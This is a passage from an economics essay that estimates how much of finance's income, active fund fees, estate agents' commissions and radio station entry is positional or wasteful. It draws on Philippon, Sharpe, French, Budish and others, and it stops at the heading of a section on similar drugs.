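In American data from 1886 to 2015, the unit cost of finance, meaning the yearly cost of creating and maintaining a dollar of financial assets, stays around two cents, or 2 percent. If borrowers pay 6 percent, savers therefore get about 4. The industry's share of output is the unit cost multiplied by the ratio of assets to output. At a unit cost of 2 percent, a sector that takes 7 percent of output must be managing assets worth three and a half times output.

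The unit cost of finance did not fall when computers arrived, which is puzzling. In a 2011 article, Philippon estimated that this cost had ranged from 1.3 to 2.3 percent over 130 years. He compared finance with retailers and wholesalers, which also stand between producers and users and also invested heavily in information technology. Judging by their example, the technology should have made finance smaller, but finance grew.

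One possible explanation is that the work got harder. Suppose a lender has $100 million in loans to large companies and spends $1 million a year on them, a unit cost of 1 percent. It then lends $10 million to small firms, which need three times as much checking per dollar, so its costs rise by $300,000. Its measured unit cost rises to about 1.2 percent, although it is as efficient as before. If each dollar lent to a small firm counts as three, the adjusted assets are $130 million and the unit cost is 1 percent again. Philippon adjusted for new companies and poorer households in a similar way. The adjusted unit cost is lower, but it shows no significant fall over time either.

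Philippon's 2019 paper reports that the cost had begun to decline in the previous five years, but this is a short part of a series that ends in 2015.

Bazot (2024), in *Deregulation and Financial Intermediation Cost*, found that unit costs fell in most of 15 countries, but not in the United States or Britain, the two largest providers of financial services. Bazot suggests that weaker reforms and less competition may explain the difference. If that is right, part of the American figure is profit that competition would have removed, which is a transfer from customers to financial firms rather than a contest. In Australia, Colombage, Baur and Lan (2023), in *The Cost of Financial Intermediation in Australia*, found that the cost fell despite seemingly weak competition among banks, and linked the fall to lower interest rates.

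One weakness of the measure is that it can rise with interest rates even when the work doesn't change. A bank that pays nothing on current accounts earns more when rates are 10 percent than when they are 2 percent, for the same work. Bazot's earlier study of 20 countries, *Financial intermediation cost, rents, and productivity*, found that unit costs were much higher in the 1970s and 1980s, when interest rates were high. Another of Bazot's papers, *Financial Consumption and the Cost of Finance*, argues that the industry's wages and profits leave out banks' capital gains, dividends and interest on securities, so they don't capture everything that users pay. The measure is therefore better at showing that American finance didn't get much cheaper than at explaining why.

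### Where the growth came from

In *The Growth of Finance* (2013), Greenwood and Scharfstein traced most of the US financial sector's expansion between 1980 and 2007 to asset management and household credit. Asset managers' revenue reached $342 billion in 2007, more than four times the 1997 level. Over the same decade, revenue from the activities people usually associate with Wall Street (trading commissions, trading gains and underwriting) fell as a percentage of output.

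Much of the extra revenue came from rising share prices. A manager who charges 1 percent on $1 million of shares earns $10,000 a year. If the shares double in price, the manager earns $20,000 for looking after the same shares. The unit cost is still 1 percent, so Philippon's series can stay flat while the price of the same work doubles.

Since the crisis, the sector's overall size has been steady, but its fees have diverged. Conversable Economist's *The US Financial Services Industry* (2025) describes very low fees for ordinary funds and high fees for hedge funds and private equity. Some of these fees pay managers to try to beat the market, which investors as a group cannot do.

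Household credit, the other source of growth, rose from 48 percent of output in 1980 to 99 percent in 2007, mostly through mortgages. It lets a young family buy a home before it has saved the full price, but it also helps buyers outbid each other. If everyone who wants one of ten lakeside plots can borrow another $100,000, prices rise, ten families still get the plots, and the work of arranging the larger loans is wasted. Philippon's *Finance, productivity, and distribution* makes this argument about land in general, and cites cross-country comparisons in which lending to firms predicted higher output per person and lending to households did not. Such comparisons can't rule out that fast-growing countries have more firms worth lending to.

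Finance also competes for people. Its employees earned about the same as workers elsewhere in 1980 and 70 percent more in 2006. Of Harvard College's 2008 graduates, 28 percent went into the sector, compared with 6 percent around 1970. In the model in Philippon's *Financiers vs. Engineers* (2007), each extra financier helps inventors to borrow but leaves one fewer person to invent. Subsidizing finance makes sense in the model if progress depends mainly on how much inventors invest, and taxing it can make sense if progress depends on how many inventors there are, but the model doesn't show which is true.

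### What early news is worth

In *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971), the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that information can be worth a lot to its owner and nothing to society.

Suppose a storm has ruined part of the wheat harvest, and everyone will hear of it on Friday. A merchant pays $5,000 to find out on Monday, buys 100,000 bushels from farmers at $5 and sells them on Friday at $6. The merchant gains $100,000, before subtracting the cost of the news. The farmers who sold are $100,000 worse off than if they had waited. The trade produces no extra wheat, so the only change for society is the $5,000 spent on getting the news four days early.

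The result depends on nobody being able to use the news. If the merchant's purchase had raised the price on Monday, and the higher price had led bakers to save flour or a ship's captain to bring wheat from elsewhere, the purchase would have done some good. Hirshleifer distinguished this sort of foreknowledge, of facts that time will reveal anyway, from the discovery of something that would otherwise have stayed unknown, such as a better strain of wheat.

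Early news can even do harm. If a town learned in January which house would burn down in June, no insurer would cover that house. Before the news, every owner could have insured against fire for a small premium, so all of them would have been better off not knowing.

Cochrane remarks that a trader never collects the full value of information, yet pays too much to be first with it. Both remarks fit this distinction. Research that finds out something about a company can guide investment for years, whereas paying to learn it a moment before others do is foreknowledge.

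### A race measured in millionths of a second

Some trading firms now compete to trade at stale prices, over delays too short for any factory to react to the news. Suppose a market maker, a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell a share, is offering 10,000 shares in London at $10.01. A related price moves elsewhere, and every fast firm calculates that the share is now worth $10.03. Four of them send orders to buy at the old price, while the market maker sends a message to cancel its offer. The exchange handles messages in the order they arrive, so the market maker loses $200 to the fastest of the four unless its cancellation arrives first.

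If all five firms are equally fast, each has one chance in five of being first. Each of the four buyers makes $40 on average, and the market maker loses $160. A buyer that gets a slightly faster connection wins every time and makes $200, so the lead is worth up to $160 a race. Once the others buy the same connection, each buyer is back to $40 but has higher costs. They still have to upgrade, because a buyer that doesn't gets nothing. The market maker covers its losses by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices, so ordinary investors pay for the race.

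Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim documented this in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) by comparing a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, traded in Chicago, with a New York fund that tracks the same index. The two should always move together, but one briefly lags behind the other at times. The typical lag that a trader could exploit shrank from 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 to 7 thousandths in 2011, yet the typical profit per unit traded hardly changed. They estimated the total profit available from this one pair at about $75 million a year. In 2010 Spread Networks opened a cable between the two cities that cost about $300 million and cut the round trip for data from 16 thousandths of a second to 13.

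The prize does not shrink as firms get faster, because it depends on how often prices jump and how many shares are on offer at the time. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges collect orders for a fraction of a second and then execute them together at a single price. Arriving a few millionths of a second earlier would then be worth almost nothing, because the market maker would usually have time to cancel its stale offer, and firms trying to buy at the old price would have to outbid each other until the price reached $10.03.

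For years nobody could count the races, because ordinary market data record completed trades and the offers on display but not the orders that came too late. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* compares using such data to seeing only the winner of a race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, counted the races using the London Stock Exchange's record of every message, including failed attempts to trade or cancel.

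Aquilina and colleagues found about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and the researchers attribute about 20 percent of trading volume to them. Six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of the wins and losses. A tick is the smallest step by which a price can move, and the average race was worth only about half a tick.

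These small amounts add up to a tax on trading of roughly half a basis point, or 50 cents on a $10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that market designs that ended the races would cut the cost of trading by 17 percent, and that the races are worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. The worldwide figure scales up results from London and leaves out futures, currencies and bonds.

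Nearly all of that $5 billion is positional, since a stale price would correct itself a moment later whoever won. The figure is the size of the prize, not the amount wasted. In the lottery model, six equal contestants would spend five-sixths of the prize. Part of what the firms spend goes to exchanges, for faster data and for space next to the exchanges' computers, and any profit the exchanges make on this is a transfer. The race is the best-measured contest in finance, but the prize is only about 0.2 percent of what the American financial sector alone earns.

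### Slower information

Other traders spend months studying a company. If their work is useful, share prices should have become better guides to companies' future earnings as the sector grew. Jennie Bai, Thomas Philippon and Alexi Savov tested this in *Have Financial Markets Become More Informative?* (2016). For each year since 1960, they measured how well differences in market value among large American companies predicted differences in their later earnings. The predictions improved for earnings three to five years ahead. Share prices also became better predictors of companies' investment, and investment became a better predictor of earnings.

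This matters for Hirshleifer's argument because a company can build or cancel a factory within three years. The improvement was greatest for companies whose shares institutions owned and traded most, as one would expect if professional investors caused it. But those companies may also have started publishing better accounts, which could explain some of the improvement. *Where Has All the Data Gone?* (2022), by Maryam Farboodi and colleagues, found that the gains were concentrated in large, fast-growing companies, so a good deal of the extra research did little to improve the prices of other shares.

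Kurlat estimates that each extra dollar of private value from expertise in junk bonds creates 16 cents of social value, which is a more direct measure of the gap between the two. When a bank learns to recognize a company that is likely to default and refuses to sell its bonds, the bank avoids a loss, but the loss only moves if a less expert bank takes the company on. Society gains when better sorting allows more sound companies to raise money on good terms.

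Kurlat showed that the ratio depends on three things a researcher can measure: underwriters' profits, the share of bad bonds among those sold, and how many more good bonds come to market when more money flows in. The last matters most for the argument because, if sound companies would have issued their bonds anyway, extra expertise only changes which bank ends up with the bad ones. Sorting good borrowers from bad is most of the job in this market, so we can learn little from the estimate about payments or home insurance.

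### The case for a large sector

John Cochrane argues in *Finance: Function Matters, Not Size* (2013) that economists can't tell whether an industry is too big from its share of output, and have to identify something that distorts its prices or incentives. Demand for finance may have grown because more people had savings to invest and houses to buy. This is a good answer to anyone who treats finance's 7 percent share of output as proof of waste. Higher demand accounts for the growth in assets, but it doesn't explain why the cost per dollar hasn't fallen. The races in London are also the kind of specific fault that Cochrane asks critics to find.

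Ease of trading is valuable too. People invest more readily in a thirty-year project if they can sell their stake tomorrow. If investors want an extra percentage point a year on shares that are hard to sell, a company raising $10 million pays $100,000 more a year. Philippon accepts that trading has become cheaper. But by 2011 Americans were trading shares at least three times as much, relative to output, as at any earlier time, and he had not yet seen evidence that this had improved prices or the sharing of risk. The 2016 study of share prices supplied some evidence on prices, but none on risk.

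New firms probably gain the most from finance because they depend more on outside money. Greenwood and Scharfstein criticise persistently high fees but conclude that professional asset management drew more people into the stock market and spread their risks, which likely lowered the cost of capital, especially for young companies. Poorer countries with deeper credit markets in 1960 grew faster over the next 35 years, but Philippon reports no significant link between credit and growth among the rich countries of the OECD. A country seems to gain far more from its first banks and stock markets than from their latest expansion.

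### How much of the income is contested

Philippon estimated in the 2011 article that if the extra trading had improved neither prices nor risk sharing, American finance was larger than necessary by about 2 percentage points of output, or $280 billion a year at the time. Philippon put the whole sector at almost 9 percent of output, so the excess would be a little over a fifth of it. Lockwood and colleagues used figures for finance in which each dollar earned is worth about 67 cents to society, which would make the excess share about a third.

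A fifth to a third of the sector's 2025 income is about $480 billion to $710 billion, or 1.5 to 2.3 percent of American output. The lower end is easier to defend. The entire securities industry, which includes asset managers and investment banks, was about a fifth of the sector in 2007, and part of its work is plainly useful, such as running cheap index funds and helping companies issue shares. Reaching a third would require counting a good deal of ordinary banking or insurance as well. Even the estimate of a fifth rests on the assumption that the extra trading achieved nothing, which the improvement in share prices partly contradicts.

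The left-leaning Roosevelt Institute's *Overcharged* (2016) estimates excess costs of up to $22.7 trillion between 1990 and 2023, or about $670 billion a year. The similarity to the other figures is mostly a coincidence, because this total includes the cost of the 2008 crisis, which was not a zero-sum contest, and excess pay and profits, which transferred money without using it up.

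## Active investment management: the arithmetic of beating the market

Investors as a group can't beat the market because together they own it and earn whatever it earns. William Sharpe turned this observation into a short proof in *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (1991). He defines a passive investor as one who holds every stock in the market in proportion to its total market value, and an active investor as anyone who doesn't.

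Suppose a stock market consists of a brewery worth $60 million and an airline worth $40 million. Over a year the brewery's shares rise by 20 percent and the airline's fall by 10 percent, so the market grows from $100 million to $108 million, a return of 8 percent. Passive investors own 40 percent of each company and earn 8 percent. Active investors own the other 60 percent of each company, so together they also earn 8 percent, however they divide the shares among themselves.

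One active investor may have put $30 million into the brewery alone and made 20 percent. The other active investors then held the remaining $6 million of the brewery and $24 million of the airline, and lost 4 percent. Each side invested $30 million, and the winner finished 12 points above the market while the others finished 12 points below it.

The sizes of the two groups don't matter. If passive investors own a fraction p of the market, the market returns R and active investors average A, then

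pR + (1 − p)A = R

which is true only if A equals R. Costs then separate the two groups, because active investors pay for research and more trading. If passive investors pay 0.1 percent a year and active investors pay 0.8 percent, a market return of 8 percent leaves them with 7.9 and 7.2 percent. Over 30 years at those rates, $10,000 grows to about $97,900 for the passive investor and $80,500 for the active one.

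### What Americans pay to try

In *The Cost of Active Investing* (2008), the economist Kenneth French estimated the national cost of investing in stocks. In 2006, mutual fund fees came to 0.32 percent of the value of the US stock market, the management costs of institutions such as pension funds to 0.09 percent, hedge fund fees to 0.13 percent, and payments to brokers and dealers for trading to 0.21 percent, for a total of 0.75 percent.

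He then worked out what the same investors would have paid if all of them had been passive. Fund investors would have paid the fee on a Vanguard fund that holds the whole US market, and institutions would have paid what they already paid for index portfolios. There would have been no hedge funds, and 10 percent of shares would have changed hands in a year instead of 173 percent. The total cost would have been 0.09 percent. In 2006, investors actually paid $101.8 billion more than that, or more than $330 for every person in the country.

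Between 1980 and 2006 the difference averaged 0.67 percent of the market's value a year, and it stayed between 0.61 and 0.74 percent in all but three years. Trading costs fell from 0.55 to 0.21 percent of the market's value over that period, even though turnover quadrupled. Investors spent most of the saving on fund and hedge fund fees. Total spending stayed level while trading got cheaper, as in the lottery model, although part of the stability comes from French's assumption about passive turnover.

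French's estimate leaves out the time people spend picking their own shares, which biases it downward. It also includes the fees that managers pay themselves on their own money in their funds, which biases it upward, mostly for hedge funds.

Fund fees have since fallen. Li (2026), in *Trends in the Expenses and Fees of Funds, 2025*, reports that the average actively managed equity mutual fund charged 1.08 percent in 1996 and 0.64 percent in 2025. The average for index equity funds, which copy a list of shares such as the S&P 500, fell from 0.27 to 0.05 percent. Index funds' share of the money in long-term US funds grew from 19 percent in 2010 to 52 percent in 2025.

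Index funds own a much smaller share of the stock market itself. At the end of 2025 they held 19 percent and active funds held 11 percent, according to *US-Registered Investment Companies* (2026) from ICI, the fund industry's trade association. Pension funds, hedge funds, individuals and others own the rest, and some of them also track indexes.

Active funds hold 11 percent of the market and charge fees 0.59 percentage points above those of index funds, which costs their investors an extra 0.065 percent of the market's value a year. The same part of French's estimate was about 0.25 percent in 2006. Investors did not save all of the difference, because many financial advisers who used to be paid through fund fees now bill clients directly. The comparison leaves out hedge funds, whose fees were growing fastest in French's data. Active US stock funds held $8.6 trillion in June 2026, according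 to ICI's *Active and Index Investing, June 2026* (2026), so the extra cost is still roughly $50 billion a year.

### How active funds have done

Most active mutual funds don't beat the market. Ganti, Flaherty and Didio (2026), in *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026*, found that 79 percent of active funds investing in large American companies did worse than the S&P 500 in 2025, and 67 percent did in the first half of 2026. Sharpe's proof doesn't guarantee that active mutual funds lose, because they are only some of the active investors and could beat the market at the expense of individuals who trade badly.

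They work for S&P Dow Jones Indices, which earns licence fees from funds that track its indexes. Morningstar's *US Active/Passive Barometer Report* (2026) reaches a similar result, though, by comparing active funds with real index funds after fees. Only 13 percent of active large-company funds both survived the ten years to June 2026 and beat the average index fund. The figure was 25 percent across all types of fund, 33 percent for the cheapest fifth of funds and 20 percent for the most expensive fifth.

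Active funds did better in some markets. Only 38 percent of emerging-market funds and 42 percent of general investment-grade bond funds fell behind their benchmarks in the first half of 2026. This doesn't contradict the proof, because funds often hold assets outside their benchmark. A large-company fund that also owns some smaller companies will look skilful in a year when smaller companies do well, as Sharpe warned in 1991.

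These scorecards also count each fund equally, while the proof weights funds by the dollars they manage. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025* reports that 67 percent of institutional accounts invested in large American companies lagged the S&P 500 even before fees. This is consistent with the proof if many accounts fall slightly behind and a few, or some very large ones, finish well ahead.

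Some funds beat the market for years, but it is hard to tell whether they did so through skill or luck. If 3,200 funds had no skill and an even chance of beating the market each year, about 100 of them would beat it five years running. Eugene Fama and Kenneth French tried to separate skill from luck in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (2010). They adjusted each fund's past returns as if its manager had just enough skill to cover costs. They then drew months at random to build thousands of alternative histories, which showed how well the best funds would do by luck. Few real funds did well enough to suggest that they could cover their costs. When Fama and French added the fees back, they found signs of skill among the very best funds and signs that the very worst did worse than bad luck would explain.

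More recent results also look like luck. Of the US stock funds in the top quarter in 2021, 0.46 percent stayed there every year through 2025, according to ETF Trends. If each fund had a one-in-four chance of staying there each year, 0.39 percent would have done so. This is weaker evidence against skill than it seems, because investors put more money into successful funds, and a manager with $10 billion finds it harder to buy bargains than one with $100 million.

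The positional share is about the same whether the winners are skilled or lucky. A manager who beats the market by 2 points takes those points from other investors either way.

### Why passive investors have to trade

Sharpe's proof assumes that passive investors already own the market and never need to trade. In *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management* (2018), the economist Lasse Heje Pedersen points out that the market keeps changing, because companies issue new shares, buy back old ones, and join or leave the stock exchange. Someone who bought every American share in 1926 and then never traded would have owned only about 60 percent of the market ten years later. Passive investors therefore have to trade to keep holding everything in proportion, and active investors may get better prices in those trades.

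Companies going public usually sell their shares for less than the price they then trade at, by 10 to 20 percent on average. Suppose a company sells shares at $10 and they trade at $11.50 the next day. Active investors who have studied the company buy at $10, and index funds that were not in the sale buy from them at $11.50. New listings add about 1.2 percent to the market each year, so at a 15 percent discount active investors gain about 0.18 percentage points a year over passive ones. Later share issues add about 0.06 points. Index funds pay what the shares are worth, so the gain comes mostly from the companies' original owners, who sold for too little.

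Index funds lose when an index changes. They buy new shares on the day the shares join the index, and shares joining the S&P 500 have risen by an average of 8.8 percent between the announcement and that day. Pedersen cites an estimate that such changes cost S&P 500 investors at least 0.21 to 0.28 percentage points a year. Comparing a fund's return with the index doesn't reveal this loss, because the index also adds the shares at the higher price.

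Active investors provide a service here, since somebody has to sell when the index funds all want to buy. But a trader who buys after the announcement to resell a few days later adds no new information about the company, so part of the gain is a reward for buying first.

If active investors gain 0.24 points from new shares, the gap in the earlier example shrinks from 0.7 to 0.46 points. Pedersen thinks this gain may be smaller than typical fees. He has a financial interest in the argument as a principal at AQR, a firm that sells active management, yet he agrees that cheap index funds have been the better choice for the average individual. For institutions, he cites a study in which the institutions' managers beat their benchmarks by 0.42 points a year after fees.

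### Who pays for accurate prices

Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), concluded that share prices must stay wrong enough for investors to recover the cost of the research that keeps prices roughly right. If prices reflected everything that research could uncover, nobody would pay an analyst, because the price would contain the analyst's findings for free. But if nobody paid analysts, prices would reflect no research, and the first person to do some could make a fortune.

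In their model, part of a share's return is something a trader can learn by paying a cost *c*, and the rest is unpredictable. Traders who don't pay can still watch the price, which rises when informed traders buy. It is an imperfect guide, because the price also moves when the supply of shares changes for unrelated reasons. More traders pay for the information until those who have it are no better off than those who don't. At that point,

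(variance of the return for someone who sees only the price) / (variance for someone who paid) = e^(2ac)

where *a* measures how much traders dislike risk. If *ac* is 0.05, people who only watch the price face about 10.5 percent more variance than people who paid. If the information were almost free, the ratio would be close to 1 and the price would give nearly all of it away.

Informed traders spend exactly as much on research as they gain from trading on it, as in a contest with full dissipation. But unlike the shoe shops' advertisements, the research also makes prices more accurate for people who didn't pay for it.

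Sharpe's proof doesn't measure this benefit because it compares two groups of investors in the same market. Suppose companies would invest less wisely if no investors did research, and the market would return 7.5 percent instead of 8. If active investors own 60 percent of the market, investors as a whole earn 7.48 percent after costs with research (0.6 × 7.2 + 0.4 × 7.9). Without it, everyone is passive and earns 7.4 percent. Active investors still earn less than passive ones, but their research raises the return for investors as a whole. If research added only 0.2 points to the market's return, investors as a whole would be worse off. The break-even point is 0.42 points, the extra cost of active investing spread over the whole market.

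The proof shows that active investors can beat the market only at each other's expense, but whether their research is worth its cost depends on how much it improves companies' decisions. Grossman and Stiglitz's model can't answer that question because it doesn't include companies making decisions. French doesn't estimate the improvement either, and he sees no reason to expect the market to produce the right amount of research.

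Pedersen describes what would happen if nobody did research. Passive investors would buy a slice of every new company at any price, so anyone could sell shares in a hopeless business, and after enough bankruptcies investors would stop buying new shares. This is a strong argument for having some active investors, but it doesn't justify the current number. Active funds' share of the US stock market fell from 18 percent in 2015 to 11 percent in 2025. If this decline had made prices much less accurate, the remaining managers should have found more bargains. Instead, 2025 was the fourth-worst year for large-company managers in S&P's records, according to InvestmentNews' *Active managers stumble again in 2025 as large caps dominate* (2026). Hedge funds may have found the bargains first, but these results don't suggest a shortage of research.

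### How much of the fee is positional

The average active equity fund charges 0.64 percent a year, while an index fund offers the same spread of shares for 0.05 percent. On Sharpe's arithmetic, the other 0.59 points pay for a contest with other investors, so 92 percent of the fee is positional. Pedersen's correction lowers the positional part to 0.35 points, or 55 percent of the fee, if the 0.24 points that active investors gain from new shares are fair payment for a service. That assumption is generous, because some of the gain comes from being quick or well connected.

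Grossman and Stiglitz's argument gives no fixed percentage. Trading gains still come entirely at other investors' expense, but the positional share of the fee could be anywhere from zero to 92 percent, depending on what accurate prices are worth. The only measured ratio available is Kurlat's, which puts the social value of expertise in junk bonds at 16 cents per dollar of private gain. Applied to the 0.59 points, it would make 77 percent of the fee positional. But junk bonds are a different market, and Kurlat's ratio is for the last dollar of gain, where the positional share is probably higher than average.

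These cases fall between 55 and 92 percent unless accurate prices are worth much more than Kurlat's ratio implies. For active US stock funds, that range is about $30 billion to $50 billion a year.

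## Firm entry and duplicated research

A firm that opens in an established market can make a profit entirely from customers who were already buying from someone else. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, worked out when this business stealing leads to too many firms. If opening a business has a fixed cost, such as a lease or a machine, several firms may each pay it to sell nearly the same total quantity of goods that fewer firms would have sold.

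Suppose firms sell identical bags of ice in a resort town. A bag costs $2 to make, and each firm needs a plant that costs $100 a day to run. Nobody buys ice at $10, and each dollar off that price sells 100 more bags a day. Each firm decides how much to make, given what the others make.

| Firms | Price | Bags sold per day | Profit per firm | Total gain to customers and firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
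| 3 | $4.00 | 600 | $300 | $2,700 |
| 4 | $3.60 | 640 | $156 | $2,672 |
| 7 | $3.00 | 700 | $0 | $2,450 |

The fourth firm opens because it can make a profit of $156 a day. It sells 160 bags, but the other three firms each cut back by 40, so total output rises by only 40. Those 40 bags are worth $72 more to their buyers than they cost to make, but the fourth plant costs $100 to run, which leaves the town $28 a day worse off. Firms keep opening until there are seven and none makes a profit. Together, the last four plants cost $400 a day and add 100 bags.

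For a small entrant, the general rule is

effect on everyone = entrant's profit − (price − cost of one more unit) × sales that other firms lose

If ice sold for what a bag costs to make, the last term would be zero, because a rival would lose no profit when it lost a sale. Free entry would then bring the right number of firms. It brings too many when firms charge more than their product costs to make and also take sales from each other, and both are common.

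The number of surplus firms is a poor guide to the loss. The loss in the ice market is 7.8 percent of what ice could be worth to the town if plants cost nothing and ice sold at cost. When fixed costs are low enough that eight firms would be best, 26 enter, but the loss is only 3.8 percent, because each surplus firm costs little to set up and competition has pushed the price closer to cost. If the firms keep the price at the monopoly level instead, entry doesn't benefit customers, and new firms enter until their set-up costs use up all the profit. The loss then approaches half of what the market could be worth, however small the fixed cost is.

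Assuming identical products makes entry look worse than it usually is. Suppose the fourth firm sells lemon sorbet, which the town has never had. Some customers would pay $6 for a tub that costs them $4, and the firm doesn't collect the other $2. The firm may stay out even though the town would be better off with it. Mankiw and Whinston show that a market can have too many firms or too few, depending on how much people value variety, so we can't tell from the theory alone whether a real market has too many.

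### Radio stations

Radio is a good place to measure excess entry because a station's costs hardly depend on how many people listen. Berry and Waldfogel (1999), in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, used data on advertising prices, listening and the number of stations in American cities. They estimated how much an extra station adds to total listening and how much it takes from other stations. They inferred costs by assuming that stations enter until the next one would lose money.

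*Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* estimates that there were about four times too many stations, and that free entry cost stations and advertisers 45 percent of the industry's revenue compared with the best number of stations. This leaves out the listeners, who don't pay. Entry would have been about right if an extra hour of listening were worth roughly three times as much to the listener as to advertisers. An earlier version of the paper, which covered 135 metropolitan areas, put the advertisers' payment at 4.5 cents per listener-hour, so the threshold is around 14 cents. People could easily value an hour of radio at more than that, so the 45 percent is a weak basis for calling the stations wasteful.

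The 1999 model also treated all stations as equally good substitutes, though a country music fan gains little from a fifth news station. *Optimal Product Variety in Radio Markets* (Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel, 2015) separated stations by format and quality, using data from 2001. It inferred limits on costs from the number of stations in each format. If a city has three rock stations, the third must be covering its costs, and a fourth would presumably lose money.

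A planner who cared only about stations and advertisers would close 50 to 60 percent of stations in most formats, so there were about twice as many as that planner would keep. The old model, rerun on the new data, again put the figure at four times as many. Ignoring variety, as the old model did, therefore roughly doubled the apparent excess. Berry and colleagues also converted listeners' enjoyment into money under several assumptions and concluded that there were probably still too many stations. That conclusion is more persuasive than the 1999 one, but it depends on those assumptions because listeners' enjoyment has no market price.

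### Estate agents

Entry by estate agents comes closer to doing nothing for customers. American agents have typically charged about 6 percent of the sale price wherever they work. The commission is therefore $30,000 on a $500,000 house and $6,000 on a $100,000 flat, according to pages from the main study reproduced in Autor's *Applied competitive analysis continued* (2025). The more expensive home may need somewhat more work, but hardly five times as much.

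Suppose 20 agents in a town sell 100 houses a year at $100,000 each. They share $600,000 in commission, or $30,000 each, the same as they could earn in other jobs. If house prices double and nobody else becomes an agent, each earns $60,000, and the extra $600,000 is a transfer from home sellers. But the higher pay attracts people from other jobs until there are 40 agents, each selling half as many houses and earning $30,000 again. Sellers still pay the extra $600,000, no agent is better off, and the town has lost the work the 20 new agents did in their old jobs. Autor sets out the same argument in more general form in *Applied Competitive Analysis*.

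Hsieh and Moretti tested this in *Can Free Entry be Inefficient?* (2002) by comparing cities as their land prices changed. In cities where land became more expensive, a larger fraction of people worked as real estate agents, each agent sold fewer houses per hour, and agents' real wages stayed the same. *The Tragedy of the Commission* (2005), Hsieh's summary for the US Justice Department, compares Boston and Minneapolis. In 1980, a typical house cost $100,000 in both cities, and agents sold six a year in Boston and seven in Minneapolis. By 1990, the price had doubled in Boston but not changed in Minneapolis, and agents sold 3.3 houses a year in Boston and 6.6 in Minneapolis. A 6 percent commission on those sales comes to $39,600 a year per agent in both cities.

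Hsieh and Moretti could not completely rule out that agents in expensive cities give better service, but they found that buyers spent only slightly more time searching as prices rose, and that houses sold faster. The extra agents spent much of their time looking for clients by cold calling, knocking on doors and handing out notepads or free pumpkins. Each agent has to do more of this when there are more agents, for the same reason that the shoe shops had to match each other's advertising.

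Across 282 metropolitan areas, Hsieh estimated the waste at $8.2 billion in 1990, about half of the $16 billion that agents earned. The estimate depends on using Athens, Georgia, as the benchmark for how many agents a city needs. Barwick and Pathak (2015), in *The costs of free entry*, instead modelled when people start and stop working as agents, using data on about 10,000 agents around Boston from 1998 to 2007. They estimated that halving commissions would have left 40 percent fewer agents and saved society an amount equal to 23 percent of all commissions. Homes were no more likely to sell, and did not sell faster, where competition between agents was most intense.

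In newer data, entry still seems to absorb most, but not all, of the extra commission from higher home prices. Hirsch, Macpherson and Qu (2022), in *Real Estate Agent Earnings and Local Housing Prices*, found that from 1996 to 2021, agents earned about 3 percent more where homes cost 10 percent more. Other workers in those places earned 2 percent more, so agents gained only about 1 percent relative to them.

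Between a quarter and a half of agents' income therefore looks like waste, depending on whether we compare it with halved commissions or with Athens. These results suggest that Lockwood and colleagues' value of zero for real estate is too high. The cause is unusual, since in most markets extra sellers benefit customers by lowering prices. In October 2023, a jury found that American realtors had conspired to keep commissions high and awarded nearly $1.8 billion in damages.

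### Racing to be first

Research has a fixed cost too, and two laboratories looking for the same discovery both pay it. Suppose a discovery would earn $60 million for whoever makes it first, and a laboratory that spends $20 million has a 50% chance of making it. A laboratory working alone expects to earn $30 million, or $10 million after costs.

A second laboratory with the same odds would win whenever the first fails and half the time when both succeed. Its chance of winning is three in eight, so its expected earnings are $22.5 million, for a net gain of $2.5 million. But it raises the chance of a discovery only from 50 to 75 percent. If the discovery is worth $60 million to society, that increase is worth $15 million, and the second laboratory costs society $5 million more than it adds. The other $7.5 million of its expected earnings would otherwise have gone to the first laboratory, so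 a third of those earnings is positional.

Suppose instead that the discovery is worth $100 million to society, because patients would pay more than they are charged or because other scientists build on it. The second laboratory then adds $25 million at a cost of $20 million, and the race is worth running. The laboratories behave the same way in both cases, and a third of the second one's expected earnings is still business stealing. Whether the race is wasteful depends on how much of the discovery's value goes to people other than the laboratories.

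Such races are common. According to the legal review site Jotwell, different people have often invented the same significant technology at nearly the same time, and some scholars worry that patents, which reward the first to file, encourage inventors to file before refining their work. Academic scientists have a similar incentive to rush, because credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes first.

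*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measures how rushing to publish affects the quality of research. It studies structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive gives each structure objective quality scores, which make rushed work detectable. In the paper's model, scientists who keep working on a project improve it but risk being beaten to publication. The most promising projects in the model attract the most competitors, so scientists rush those most.

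Data in the archive fit the model. Structures with more scientific potential attracted more competition, were finished faster and were of lower quality. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that scientists in the most competitive races deposited their results two months sooner than those working on lower-priority proteins. Important proteins might also be harder to work on, which would lower quality, but difficulty alone would not explain why the pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depend less on publishing first.

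Hill and Stein estimate that it would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion to bring the low-quality structures deposited since the archive opened in 1971 up to standard. Over about half a century, this is a modest sum for a field that helps develop drugs and vaccines. The estimate also doesn't subtract the benefit of having each result two months earlier.

Losing a race hurts scientists less than they fear. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) reports that teams beaten to a protein structure were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. According to iSchools, their papers were nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top journal. It also describes a survey of 877 structural biologists, who guessed that they had a 27 percent chance of being beaten and significantly overestimated both the risk and the penalty. Part of the rush to be first therefore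 comes from overestimating what is at stake. The losing team's work is also not all wasted, since a second structure of the same protein can be used to check the first.

### Similar drugs

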